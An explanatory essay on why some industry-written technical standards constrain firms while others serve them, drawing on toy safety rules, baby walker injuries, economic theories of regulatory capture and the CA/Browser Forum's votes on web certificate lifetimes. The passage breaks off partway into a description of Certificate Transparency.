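# Why some technical standards constrain an industry and others serve it

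## What is a technical standard, and what does it mean for industry to capture one?

A technical standard is a written specification of what a product, process or test must satisfy. Standards fix the shape of a plug, the load a ladder must bear, the noise a toy may make and the way a laboratory measures that noise. Many are voluntary, but a law or contract can make a standard binding, sometimes years after its publication. Countries set up national standards bodies in the early twentieth century and international ones during and after the Second World War, and private industry consortia have grown in importance since the 1980s, according to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

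Most organisations that publish standards are private non-profits, and the firms that will have to meet a standard often decide most of its text. Such a standard is usually called industry-led. Governments rely heavily on these standards, with mixed results. Some have pushed most of an industry into doing something it did not want to do. Others described what firms already did, or came with a test that a firm could pass without making anything safer.

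### From a draft to an obligation

For example, a subcommittee of ASTM International, a private standards organisation, drafts ASTM F963, the main toy safety standard in the United States. Staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, have worked with a task group of that subcommittee since 2009, sharing their hazard assessments and suggesting requirements, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2025).

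Standards organisations differ in how their committees agree on a text, but the rules that ISO and IEC, the two largest international standards bodies, publish for their own committees are a fair guide to the general pattern (ISO/IEC, 2026). A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least four or five of those countries must also supply experts. The experts, who serve in a personal capacity, write a draft in a working group. The committee circulates the draft for comment and revises it until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leadership decides which part is important. It does not require unanimity, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. The draft then goes to a twelve-week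 vote of national bodies, where it passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

The history of the toy standard, ASTM F963, shows that the ballot matters. In 2017, a clause exempting push and pull toys from an 85-decibel noise limit entered the standard without a ballot, and CPSC refused to give the clause legal force. The 2023 edition set a limit of 94 decibels for the noise such a toy makes when a child moves it. Although 94 decibels looks like a weaker limit, CPSC accepted it. Its staff concluded in *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) that the two limits gave the same protection, because the old one assumed an ear 25 centimetres from the toy, while the ear of a toddler walking behind a push toy is about 63.5 centimetres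 from the wheel.

Publishing a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. Conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether a product, such as a toy, meets the standard, and it may be a self-declaration, a test or an audit. For toys meant for children of 12 and under, a laboratory accepted by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must run the tests, and the maker or importer must issue a certificate. Toys for 13-year-olds may have to meet the same safety requirements, but CPSC's *Toy Safety* guidance does not require the outside test or the certificate for them.

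Someone also has to give firms a reason to comply. A retailer can do this by contract, refusing any shipment that fails the standard. A gatekeeper, which controls access to a market, can do it for thousands of sellers at once. Amazon's *Children's bicycles* policy requires a certificate and reports from an accepted laboratory for every children's bicycle on its site. Gatekeepers can also require more than the law does. In *ASTM F963-17 vs ASTM F963-23*, on Amazon's forum, a merchant posting as Seller_RS2Fi6WeRfs8o complained that the company had taken down products tested to the 2017 edition, although the merchant had stock made before 2024. Under the federal rules, the edition that applies depends on the date of manufacture, so that stock could still be legal. An Amazon employee replied that company policy now appeared to require the 2023 edition for all children's toys.

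Law puts the strongest pressure on companies to follow a standard. Congress made ASTM F963 mandatory through a 2008 act that also covers later editions. When ASTM, a private body, notifies the regulator, CPSC, of a revision, the new text becomes law 180 days later unless CPSC finds within 90 days that it does not improve safety. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who studied standard-setting with AI safety in mind, describe a common American sequence in which industry experts converge on a practice, a private body turns it into a standard and a law then refers to that standard. Lawmakers like this arrangement because it spares them technical judgements they are badly placed to make, and because a committee can usually revise a standard faster than a legislature can revise a statute.

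In the European Union, legislators first pass general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request to help apply EU product law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard for toys, a toy maker that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, the maker may still prove compliance by another technical route, though few firms have reason to take on the extra work. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard that falls short of the requirements it is meant to cover. KAN, a German body concerned with safety at work, warns in its guidance *Presumption of conformity* that a cited standard does not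 necessarily cover every hazard.

### Three things that people call capture

Industry has captured a standard when the standard's content or enforcement follows the interests of the firms it covers at the expense of its stated public purpose. The idea comes from the study of regulators. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding level of proof, which requires more than showing that a rule happens to suit an industry. Anyone alleging capture should offer an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it.

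For many standards, the public interest is already written down. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that it can be read from the purposes in statutes. For toys, Congress told CPSC to secure the highest level of safety that is feasible. Intent is harder to establish. Participants in Europe's main standards committees, for instance, promise not to reveal who else took part or whom they work for. An outsider can therefore often show that a standard is weak, but can only occasionally identify who made it so.

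Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence has reduced a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulation. Most of the capture they and their contributors found was limited in extent.

People use "capture" for at least three different faults, which need different cures. The simplest is a requirement set too low. Suppose ten kettle makers want to limit how hot the outside of a kettle may get. Nine could easily keep it to 60 degrees. The tenth sells a thin steel model that reaches 85, so the committee sets the limit at 90 to get everybody to sign. When the standard is published, every kettle on sale already passes. A requirement set at the level the least willing participant will accept is called the lowest common denominator.

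A requirement can also be strict and still serve the firms that wrote it, by shutting out their rivals. Suppose two large ladder makers own the patent on a steel hinge and persuade a committee to require it, although a newcomer's cheaper latch holds the same load. Ladders get no safer, and the newcomer has to buy a licence or leave the market. Economists long treated this as the standard case of capture, and sometimes inferred it from thin evidence. Large American textile firms that already complied with limits on cotton dust stopped asking for changes to them, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to new entrants. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, or broad public support for the limits, would explain the firms' behaviour equally well.

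A standard can also have a sound requirement but a poor test. For example, a standard for medicine bottles might rightly require that a small child cannot open the bottle, but a laboratory checks this with a machine that twists the cap. A manufacturer could then design a cap that resists twisting but comes off when a child bites it. The certificate would be accurate, but children could still get at the pills. Raising the pass mark would fix the kettle standard but not this one, because the machine measures the wrong thing.

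Real cases are harder to judge than the kettle example. Water beads are small toys that swell in liquid, some from 7 millimetres across to 50, and children who swallowed them have died when the beads blocked their intestines. ASTM F963 already had a test for expanding materials, but CPSC's staff found that beads which passed it could still be dangerous. The regulator then wrote its own rule: a small dry bead must, once fully expanded, fit through a 5-millimetre gauge. That requirement took effect in March 2026, according to CPSC's *Water Bead Toys Business Guidance*. The private standard had fallen short of its purpose after years of suggestions from CPSC's staff to the people who drafted it. This might have been capture, with toy makers resisting a stricter test, but a slow procedure or an honest disagreement about what size of bead is safe would also explain it. CPSC's account doesn't settle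 the matter. Between proposing its own rule and finalising it, CPSC tightened the gauge from 9 millimetres to 5 but relaxed the limit on acrylamide, a toxic residue in some beads, fivefold.

### Why firms are in the room

Industry's presence on a committee does not by itself cause these faults. Firms know how a plastic ages, what a tighter tolerance costs and which test a laboratory can repeat with the same result. A committee without that knowledge may well write a requirement that nobody can meet or measure. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the members it could identify on the committee writing Europe's AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. The European Commission replied with roughly this argument, calling an industry majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

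That defence is right about knowledge but underestimates the influence that knowledge brings. Committees often start without a draft, and a firm that already has an internal policy can offer it as one. The closer the final text stays to that policy, the less the firm will have to change. The firm's self-interest can also benefit the public, because if the firm with the best practice supplies the draft, its competitors have to improve to meet the standard. (Economists have used formal models of committees to study why the competitors would agree to this.) A large share of industry members on a committee is therefore a reason to examine the standard's text more closely, but it doesn't show what effect the text has.

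### Did practice change, and did the harm fall?

A better test is whether the standard made firms do something they would not have done anyway, and whether the harm it was meant to reduce fell. The kettle standard fails the first part. The ladder and bottle-cap standards may pass the first part, since firms do redesign their products, but fail the second.

A reader commenting on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues argued that standards seldom influence the leaders in a field and mostly spread the leaders' practices to everyone else. If so, a standard can do a lot of good even when the best firms change nothing, and its effect will show up mainly among the laggards.

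Baby walkers, the wheeled frames that let infants move around before they can walk, are a very favourable case for industry-written standards. In 1992 American emergency rooms treated an estimated 25,700 children under 15 months for walker injuries, most of them from falls down stairs. A voluntary standard existed, but it did not deal with stairs. In August 1994 CPSC opened proceedings towards a mandatory rule. CPSC's *Safety Commission Votes To Begin Rulemaking On Baby Walkers* said the regulator could stop if the industry wrote an adequate standard of its own. Five of the commenters who opposed a mandatory rule asked for the ASTM process instead, according to CPSC's *Federal Hazardous Substances Act* notice of 2002. The revised standard, published in early 1997, required a walker to be wider than a standard doorway or to stop when a wheel dropped over the edge of a step. By 2005 the estimate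 was down to 2,600 injuries, a decrease of nearly 90 per cent, according to CPSC's *Voluntary Standard(s)* page.

A study reported by Medical Xpress (2018) found a similar drop in harm between 1990 and 2014 and traced it mainly to fewer falls down stairs, the hazard that the new test addressed. The timing suggests that firms would not have made this change unprompted, because the stair test came only after the regulator had threatened a rule.

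It is unclear how much of the fall the standard caused. CPSC (1998) put injuries at 14,300 in 1997, already 44 per cent below the 1992 figure. That drop was about half of the whole decline to 2005, yet the standard had only just appeared in 1997, and the regulator was still announcing the new generation of walkers in July 1998. Parents may have heeded warnings or bought fewer walkers. Makers may have redesigned early because they expected a rule, in which case the prospect of a rule deserves as much credit as the standard's text. The study credited standards "in part", and in CPSC papers for the later mandatory rule, the regulator's staff wrote that the reduction "may be attributed" to the stair requirement. That rule, which CPSC (2010) announced, adopted the industry's text and added stricter requirements, including a more exact stair test.

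The problem with walkers applies to standards in general. A standard normally reaches a whole market at about the same time, which leaves no comparable group of firms operating without it. Where adoption is voluntary, some firms hold out, but the early adopters were probably more careful to begin with, so comparing the two groups would make the standard look more effective than it is. Counting who profits doesn't help much either. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some.

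Famous cases add to the problem because people remember them for how they turned out. Scholars of capture have for decades quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, since it could be made useful to the railroads. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter is an interested party's prediction and not evidence of what the commission went on to do. Success stories deserve the same suspicion. The walker standard is well known because injuries fell by nine-tenths, and historians would not have written about it if they had fallen by four per cent.

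Without a comparison group, the most useful evidence tends to be narrow, such as what firms were doing before the committee met, whether the harm the test targets fell faster than other harms from the same product, and whether products that failed the test kept harming people. The walker records contain a little evidence of the third kind. CPSC knew of two walker deaths among children under 15 months between 2001 and 2003, and both involved walkers that did not meet the stair requirement. Two deaths are very few to reason from, especially without a count of how many old walkers were in use at the time.

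## Why would firms agree to a standard that costs them money?

The threat of a government rule helps explain why makers of baby walkers accepted a stair test that meant redesigning their products. Economists have proposed other reasons why firms accept costly standards, but their theories differ on which firms will push for strict ones. A committee must also agree on a single text, and the same firms can end up with very different standards depending on how they vote.

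### Nine firms and a vote

Imagine nine firms choosing a strictness level between 1 and 9. Firm 1 wants level 1, firm 2 wants level 2, and so on, and each prefers levels closer to its own. The committee starts at level 1 and goes up one level at a time as long as enough firms support the next one.

Under a unanimity rule, the standard stays at 1 because firm 1 votes against the first step. A two-thirds rule requires six votes. Firms 4 to 9 provide them for the step from 3 to 4, but only five firms want 5, so the standard stops at 4. Under simple majority, those five votes are enough, and the standard stops at 5 because only four firms want 6. ISO and IEC allow no more than a quarter of votes against, so under their limit three opponents could block a step and the standard would stop at 3.

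Unanimity produces exactly the lowest common denominator. The most careful firm's wishes hardly matter under any of these rules. Firm 9 could want level 90 and the results would be the same. But membership matters a great deal. If four more firms that want level 1 join the committee, a simple majority of the thirteen stops at 3 instead of 5.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) covers 59 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. About 34 per cent decided by majority, 27 per cent by a larger majority and 13 per cent by consensus, and the rest gave no information. The paper counts majority voting as a sign that a body is friendly to firms with a technology to promote, because they can get their designs approved more easily. In the nine-firm example, majority voting helps the firms that want strictness. Both can be true,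 since a low threshold helps whoever wants to change the status quo.

Real committees also bargain, which takes time. The best measurement of this comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its working groups need "rough consensus", in practice well over 51 per cent of active participants, and each group's chair judges when they have reached it. The share of participants who worked in the private sector rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001.

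*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) followed 2,601 drafts from 249 IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. For each group, Simcoe calculated his "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of internet domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net. Groups with a high ratio might be slow simply because they work on harder problems, so he compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process but which nobody has to follow. Firms have little reason to fight over those documents, so if commercial groups are slow only with standards, conflict is a more likely cause than difficulty.

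Simcoe found that each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any change in the time for non-binding documents. Commercial participation rose by 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of about eight months for standards that took 774 days on average. Simcoe's other main comparisons gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point, with the highest figure coming from a version that allowed for authors moving contested drafts onto the non-binding track. The effect was largest for the protocols closest to commercial applications, where firms had new products to protect, and that pattern is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

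The delays may not all have been wasteful. In Simcoe's model, a committee that waits can find a better technology, and waiting becomes excessive only if firms gain privately from having their own design chosen and can't easily compensate the losers. His evidence concerns compatibility standards, where even the losers benefit from a common protocol. With a safety standard, a firm that opposes a stricter limit benefits from every month of delay. Delays there might well be longer, but the IETF data can't show whether they are.

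### When refusing costs more than complying

Now suppose a large retailer will stock only products that meet level 7. In a committee vote, only three of the nine firms would have supported the step from 6 to 7. Suppose also that each step above a firm's preferred level costs it £1 million a year. If selling through the retailer earns each firm £10 million a year, they all comply, including firm 1, which pays £6 million a year. If it earns them only £3.5 million, firms 4, 5 and 6 still comply, but firms 1, 2 and 3 give up the retailer's customers.

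The committee's voting rule no longer matters here, because each firm compares the cost of complying with what it would lose by refusing. A gatekeeper with enough customers can impose a level that most of the industry voted against, as browser makers did to the firms that issue website certificates. But the gatekeeper must want a strict standard and be able to manage without the firms that refuse. A retailer that would lose a third of its suppliers might settle for level 5.

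A regulator's threat works in a similar way before any rule exists. Suppose firm 1 thinks there is an even chance that the government will impose level 7 if the committee does nothing. Level 7 would cost the firm £6 million, so the expected cost of doing nothing is £3 million. The firm should be willing to accept a voluntary standard as high as level 4, which would also cost it £3 million, if that would end the threat. Without the threat, its vote had held the standard at level 1 under a unanimity rule.

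If firms comply because of gatekeepers or regulators, those with the most to lose from refusing should comply first, and only after the threat appears. If firms that hardly sold through the gatekeeper complied just as early, that would count against this explanation. A vote for the standard is poor evidence either way, because a firm that expects to have to comply loses little by voting in favour.

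### Costs that fall harder on someone else

The nine-firm example simply assumes that some firms want level 9. One reason they might is that strict rules hurt other firms more.

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that affect substitute and complementary products, and price-fixing. An industry usually prefers control of entry to cash, because cash would attract new firms that take a share of it. American oil refiners got import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, although by Stigler's estimate $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Voters put up with such policies because each voter loses too little to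 make learning about them worthwhile.

Stigler's most useful example for technical standards is the weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, every American state regulated truck size and weight. Texas and Louisiana set a lower limit for trucks that competed with trains, though a weight limit looks like a measure to protect roads and a given load does the same damage whether or not the truck competes with a train. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more.

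Stigler then compared the states statistically. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better and where the average rail journey was longer, so that trucks took less of the railroads' business. The effect of rail journey length appeared for both four-wheel and six-wheel trucks. The effect of road quality was statistically weak for six-wheel trucks, which counts against the view that the limits were mainly about roads. But these are correlations across 48 states with only three explanatory variables, and Stigler conceded that good roads might be a result of trucking as well as a cause of looser limits.

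Stigler's general claim is less well supported. He tested it on the licensing of occupations, expecting large and urban occupations to win licences earlier, and acknowledged the results were "not robust". Over half of his estimates were not statistically significant. He treated regulation that plainly hurts an industry as an exception that his theory could also explain, which makes the theory hard to refute. Fifty years later, an admirer writing in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Stigler is now associated with regulatory capture, although he never used that phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

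The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. American drug approval is an example, because large companies can far more easily afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective. Stigler himself thought that politics often gave small firms more influence than their market share would. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 per cent. A committee in which each firm has one vote may also give small firms disproportionate influence, even if the standard it writes is expensive for them to meet.

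Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will push for strict technical standards where these keep out newcomers or substitutes. It also predicts that the push may come from a rival industry, as it did with trucks. A strict standard that newcomers could meet more cheaply than established firms would count against the theory, especially if the established firms had campaigned for it.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how a single firm can profit from a requirement that raises its own costs. A firm that tries to ruin its rivals by selling at a loss gives up money now for profits that may never come. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if all of them survive, because firms with higher costs produce less, which raises the price. Salop and Scheffman mentioned mandatory product standards as a way to exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant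 firm.

Their model has one large firm and many small ones. Each small firm produces until the cost of one more unit equals the price. When a standard raises that cost, the small firms cut back and the price rises. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If it holds its output steady, the share of the small firms' extra cost that ends up in the price is

1 / (1 + d / (m × s))

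where d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, s is the percentage by which small firms increase their output in response to the same rise, and m is the small firms' share of the market.

Suppose a ladder maker has 60 per cent of the market and persuades a committee to require its steel hinge. The small makers have the other 40 per cent, so m is 0.4. If d is 1 and s is 2.5, the formula gives one half, so a hinge that adds £10 to the cost of a small maker's ladder raises the price by £5. The large firm already fits the hinge to most of its ladders, so its average cost rises by only £2 and it earns an extra £3 on each ladder. If customers were more willing to go without a ladder, the price would rise less and the plan might fail.

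Salop and Scheffman also found that an industry can profit from a standard that raises every firm's costs equally. This requires barriers that keep newcomers out, customers who keep buying at a higher price, and a standard that adds more to the cost of an extra unit than to the average cost. Nine firms could then vote unanimously for an expensive standard even if none of them cared about safety. These conditions are restrictive. A one-off redesign or an annual certificate, for example, wouldn't have this effect because it raises average cost but not the cost of an extra unit.

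Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, accepted the logic of raising rivals' costs but called its practical uses "extremely limited". They examined two well-known cases that others had explained with the theory and concluded that the facts did not meet its requirements. Their finding is a good reason to ask for figures before explaining a standard this way. If the theory applies, the firm pushing hardest for the standard should be the one whose costs rise least. If its costs rose more than its rivals' did, or if neither the price nor its market share rose, it probably had another motive.

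### A certificate that customers will believe

Sometimes a firm accepts a strict test because customers won't buy without one. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a firm that can choose who certifies what it sells. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the seller's interests. A tough certifier is more likely to refuse approval, but its approval persuades more customers.

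For example, suppose smoke alarms have a hidden quality from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and neither the maker nor the customer knows it. An alarm is worth its price only if its quality is at least 6. Without a certificate, the customer expects a quality of 5 and doesn't buy. A laboratory with a pass mark of 6 would satisfy customers but fail six designs in ten. The maker does better with a laboratory whose pass mark is 2. The alarms that pass then average 6, so customers are just willing to buy, and the maker has an 80 per cent chance of passing. With a pass mark of 1, the average would fall to 5.5 and customers wouldn't buy. The maker therefore chooses the most lenient laboratory whose certificate customers will still accept, and half of the certified alarms aren't worth their price.

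A maker that customers already trust can use a more lenient laboratory. A maker that they don't yet trust needs a tougher laboratory or has to offer them something else, such as a lower price. Lerner and Tirole's theory therefore predicts that the pressure for strict certification will come from firms that customers don't yet trust, which may be newcomers. Stigler's theory suggests it would come from established firms.

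Chiao and colleagues tested part of this on their 59 standards bodies. They scored each body from 0 to 4 for friendliness to firms promoting a technology, with one point each for being a special interest group, admitting only companies, deciding by majority and being founded after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body demanded from those firms, such as licensing patents for free or accepting a ruling in a dispute. The friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions (a correlation of -0.53). That fits the theory, but the researchers called the friendliness score an imperfect approximation and could include only bodies that had survived. The concessions mostly concern patents, so the result is at best indirect evidence about safety tests.

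The model also relies on customers caring who issued the certificate. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) showed that a standards body certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. If a law accepts certificates from any laboratory on an approved list, a maker no longer has to convince customers and can look for the most lenient laboratory. Lerner and Tirole's explanation would be in doubt if makers with poor reputations used the most lenient certifiers and sold just as much as before.

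### When one firm's accident hurts the rest

Firms may also want their competitors to be safer. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), argued that firms in an industry share a reputation much as fishing boats share a stock of fish. Outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one firm damages the reputation of them all. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

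Barnett and King cite several studies of share prices that support the idea that one firm's failures can hurt its rivals. When one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. In the American chemical industry, Barnett and King found that one firm's accidents did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. But share prices don't show why rivals suffer. Investors may think less of the whole industry, or they may expect the government to impose new costs on it. Barnett and King acknowledge that earlier studies had not separated such explanations.

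A shared reputation gives firms a reason to agree to a costly standard, but also a reason to cheat on it. Suppose a safer valve costs each of nine chemical firms £3 million, and each firm that fits one reduces every firm's expected losses, including its own, by £1 million. No firm would fit the valve alone, because it would pay £3 million to save £1 million. If all nine fit it, each pays £3 million and saves £9 million. They should all vote for the standard, but once it is in force each firm would save money by quietly leaving the valve out, so someone has to check that they comply.

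If this theory is right, firms with valuable reputations should push for strict requirements soon after an accident, and those requirements should address the kind of accident that frightened the public. Evidence that customers moved from the careless firm to its competitors would count against the theory, because the competitors would then gain from accidents.

A large firm may demand more of small ones to protect the industry's shared reputation or to raise its rivals' costs, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which. A firm worried about reputation needs the small firms to comply, so it has a reason to share its designs or help with the testing, whereas a firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs is better off if they struggle. The ladder maker in the example could show that it cares about the industry's reputation by letting its competitors use the hinge free of charge.

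## How did rules for web certificates grow stricter when most issuers had voted against them?

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must check that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends a certificate, a small file that links the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key, and proves that it holds the secret half of that key. A certificate authority, or issuer, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser accepts signatures from a list of issuers, which the maker of the browser or the operating system chooses.

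An issuer on the list can generally certify any domain, according to *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024). A bank that chooses a careful issuer can therefore still be harmed by another issuer's mistakes. If criminals obtain a certificate for the bank's domain and can also intercept its customers' traffic, they can pose as the bank while the browser shows no warning. Issuers make such mistakes several times a year, according to *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017).

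In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer that had passed its audits, and obtained a certificate for Google's domains. Someone then used it to intercept the Gmail traffic of users in Iran. All the major platforms quickly stopped trusting DigiNotar, according to the certificate company SSLMate, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

### Two groups, two majorities

Issuers and browser makers negotiate the rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that adopted its Baseline Requirements for certificates in 2011. A change needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. A little over a third of the issuers can therefore block a proposal that every browser maker supports.

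The Forum has argued about the maximum lifetime of a certificate almost since it first set one. An issuer can revoke a bad certificate early, but browsers don't reliably detect the revocation, and most accept the certificate if their check gets no response. A browser can enforce the expiry date without such a check, because the date is in the certificate. Long lifetimes also let old mistakes persist. Under the 2019 rules, an issuer could check who controlled a domain, rely on that check 825 days later and issue a certificate valid for another 825 days, so an error could last four and a half years.

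The Forum's records of four votes, in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185*, *Ballot 193* (2017), *Ballot SC022v2* and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), give these results:

| Vote | Proposed limit | Issuers for / against / abstaining | Browser makers for / against / abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot 185, February 2017 | 398 days | 1 / 24 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 1 | Failed |
| Ballot 193, March 2017 | 825 days | 24 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 1 | Passed |
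| SC22, September 2019 | 398 days | 11 / 20 / 2 | 7 / 0 / 0 | Failed |
| SC-081v3, April 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25 / 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 / 0 | Passed |

In early 2017 a certificate could last up to 39 months. Google proposed cutting this to 398 days, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives certificates away, was the only issuer in favour. Among the browser makers, Google and Mozilla voted for the cut, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 voted against it, and Apple abstained. The proposal failed, and three weeks later the Forum accepted a limit of 825 days, which the issuer Entrust had proposed. No issuer voted against this compromise, although it reduced the maximum by about 30 per cent.

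By 2019 all the browser makers that voted wanted to limit certificate lifetimes to 398 days, but the proposal needed 21 of the 31 issuers' votes and got 11. The issuers mainly argued that their customers weren't ready and that renewing certificates by hand every year would be a burden. Scott Helme, who teaches web security and had long argued for shorter lifetimes, suspected that some issuers were using their customers as an excuse. To his knowledge, only about five issuers then supported ACME, the standard protocol for renewing certificates automatically. He predicted that the browser makers would make their next attempt outside the Forum.

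Five months later, at a Forum meeting in Bratislava, Apple announced that its products would reject any certificate issued from 1 September 2020 with a lifetime of more than 398 days, the limit the issuers had twice voted down. Safari, Apple's browser, had about 18 per cent of the market, according to Helme's *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, and few websites could do without visitors on iPhones. Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting the issuer's root certificate, on which all its other certificates depend.

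Apple didn't need anyone's vote to limit how long certificates could last, but its announcement did not make clear that certificates exceeding the limit would violate its policy for issuers. In *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Santoni (2020) asked Apple in May 2020 to say so publicly. The Forum later adopted the 398-day limit in its own rules.

When Apple announced the limit, 75 per cent of the certificates that Helme found on the million most popular websites already lasted 398 days or less. About 134,000 sites used the other quarter and would have to switch to shorter-lived certificates when they renewed.

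### Why the issuers stopped voting no

In January 2025, Wilson (2025) proposed a much larger cut on behalf of Apple in *Discussion Period Begins*, with support from Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo. The limit on certificate lifetimes would fall to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2028. Issuers would also have to recheck control of a domain if their last check was more than 10 days old. The version that passed in April delayed the 47-day and 10-day limits until March 2029.

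Some of the shift since 2019 came from a change in who voted. Of the 20 issuers that opposed SC22, six voted for the 2025 proposal, three abstained and eleven did not vote under the same name. Eleven of the proposal's 25 supporters had not voted in 2019. But the change in voters doesn't fully explain why nobody voted no, since nine of the old opponents took part.

Automation had made short lifetimes much easier to manage. Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team told the Forum that most web certificates already renewed automatically and lasted 90 days or less. A 47-day limit means roughly eight times as much work for a site that renews by hand, but a site with working renewal software may not have to change anything.

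The issuers also knew they might not be able to stop the change. Dickson wrote that website operators would never be ready without a firm requirement, which could come from the ballot "or possibly through a root program policy", meaning the conditions a browser maker sets for issuers. HARICA, a Greek academic issuer and the proposal's most persistent critic, wrote that issuers "will follow whatever adoption rate the Browsers decide on".

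Automation only partly explains the doubters' votes. HARICA argued that 100 days was short enough, SwissSign said the same of 90, and Buypass, a Norwegian issuer, wanted to leave the 47-day step for a later vote. They won a one-year delay, and all three then voted for 47 days. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that also preferred 100 days, said it would accept whatever result the vote produced, and abstained. The delay may have satisfied some of them. But Apple had already shown that it could act alone, so they had little chance of getting a longer limit by voting no. A yes vote at least secured a timetable they had helped to shape. The 2017 vote supports this reading, because the browser makers were divided then and none imposed the 398-day limit after the proposal failed.

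The first step has taken effect. Since 11 March 2026, SSL.com has issued certificates valid for 198 days, according to an update to its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

### Do shorter lifetimes reduce harm?

The best figures in the 2025 debate came from Zane Ma, a computer scientist whose research the proposal cited. He studied certificates that issuers had revoked because someone might have obtained the secret key, which affected about 202,000 domains between October 2021 and May 2023. Ma calculated how long the keys would have remained usable under different limits on certificate lifetimes. A 90-day maximum would have cut the total exposure by 75.2 per cent, and a 45-day maximum by 89.6 per cent.

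Both sides could use these numbers. Ma pointed out that going from 90 days to 45 removes more than half of the remaining exposure. But most of the total benefit comes from getting down to 90 days, roughly where HARICA wanted to stop.

The figures also count opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Mark Gamache, who has worked with certificates for 20 years, objected that administrators often report a key as compromised when someone has merely glimpsed it, for instance during a support call. Ma replied that 65 per cent of the cases came from a single breach at GoDaddy, in which an intruder did gain access to the keys. He acknowledged that nobody had directly measured how often attackers used such certificates. The case for a 47-day limit therefore rests on reducing the damage when something goes wrong, and nobody in the debate counted the victims it would have saved.

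### Letting outsiders see every certificate

A browser can check a certificate's lifetime by subtracting one date from another, but it can't check whether the issuer properly verified who controlled the domain. Before 2013, a wrongly issued certificate could go unnoticed until someone happened to find it. In 2011, the Turkish issuer TurkTrust mistakenly gave two customers certificates that could be used to forge certificates for any website. Sixteen months passed before one of them was used to issue a false certificate for google.com, according to SSLMate.

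Certificate Transparency, which Google started in 2013, makes such certificates much harder to hide. Suppose an issuer receives a request for a certificate for a bank's domain:

1. The issuer sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several public logs run by different organisations.
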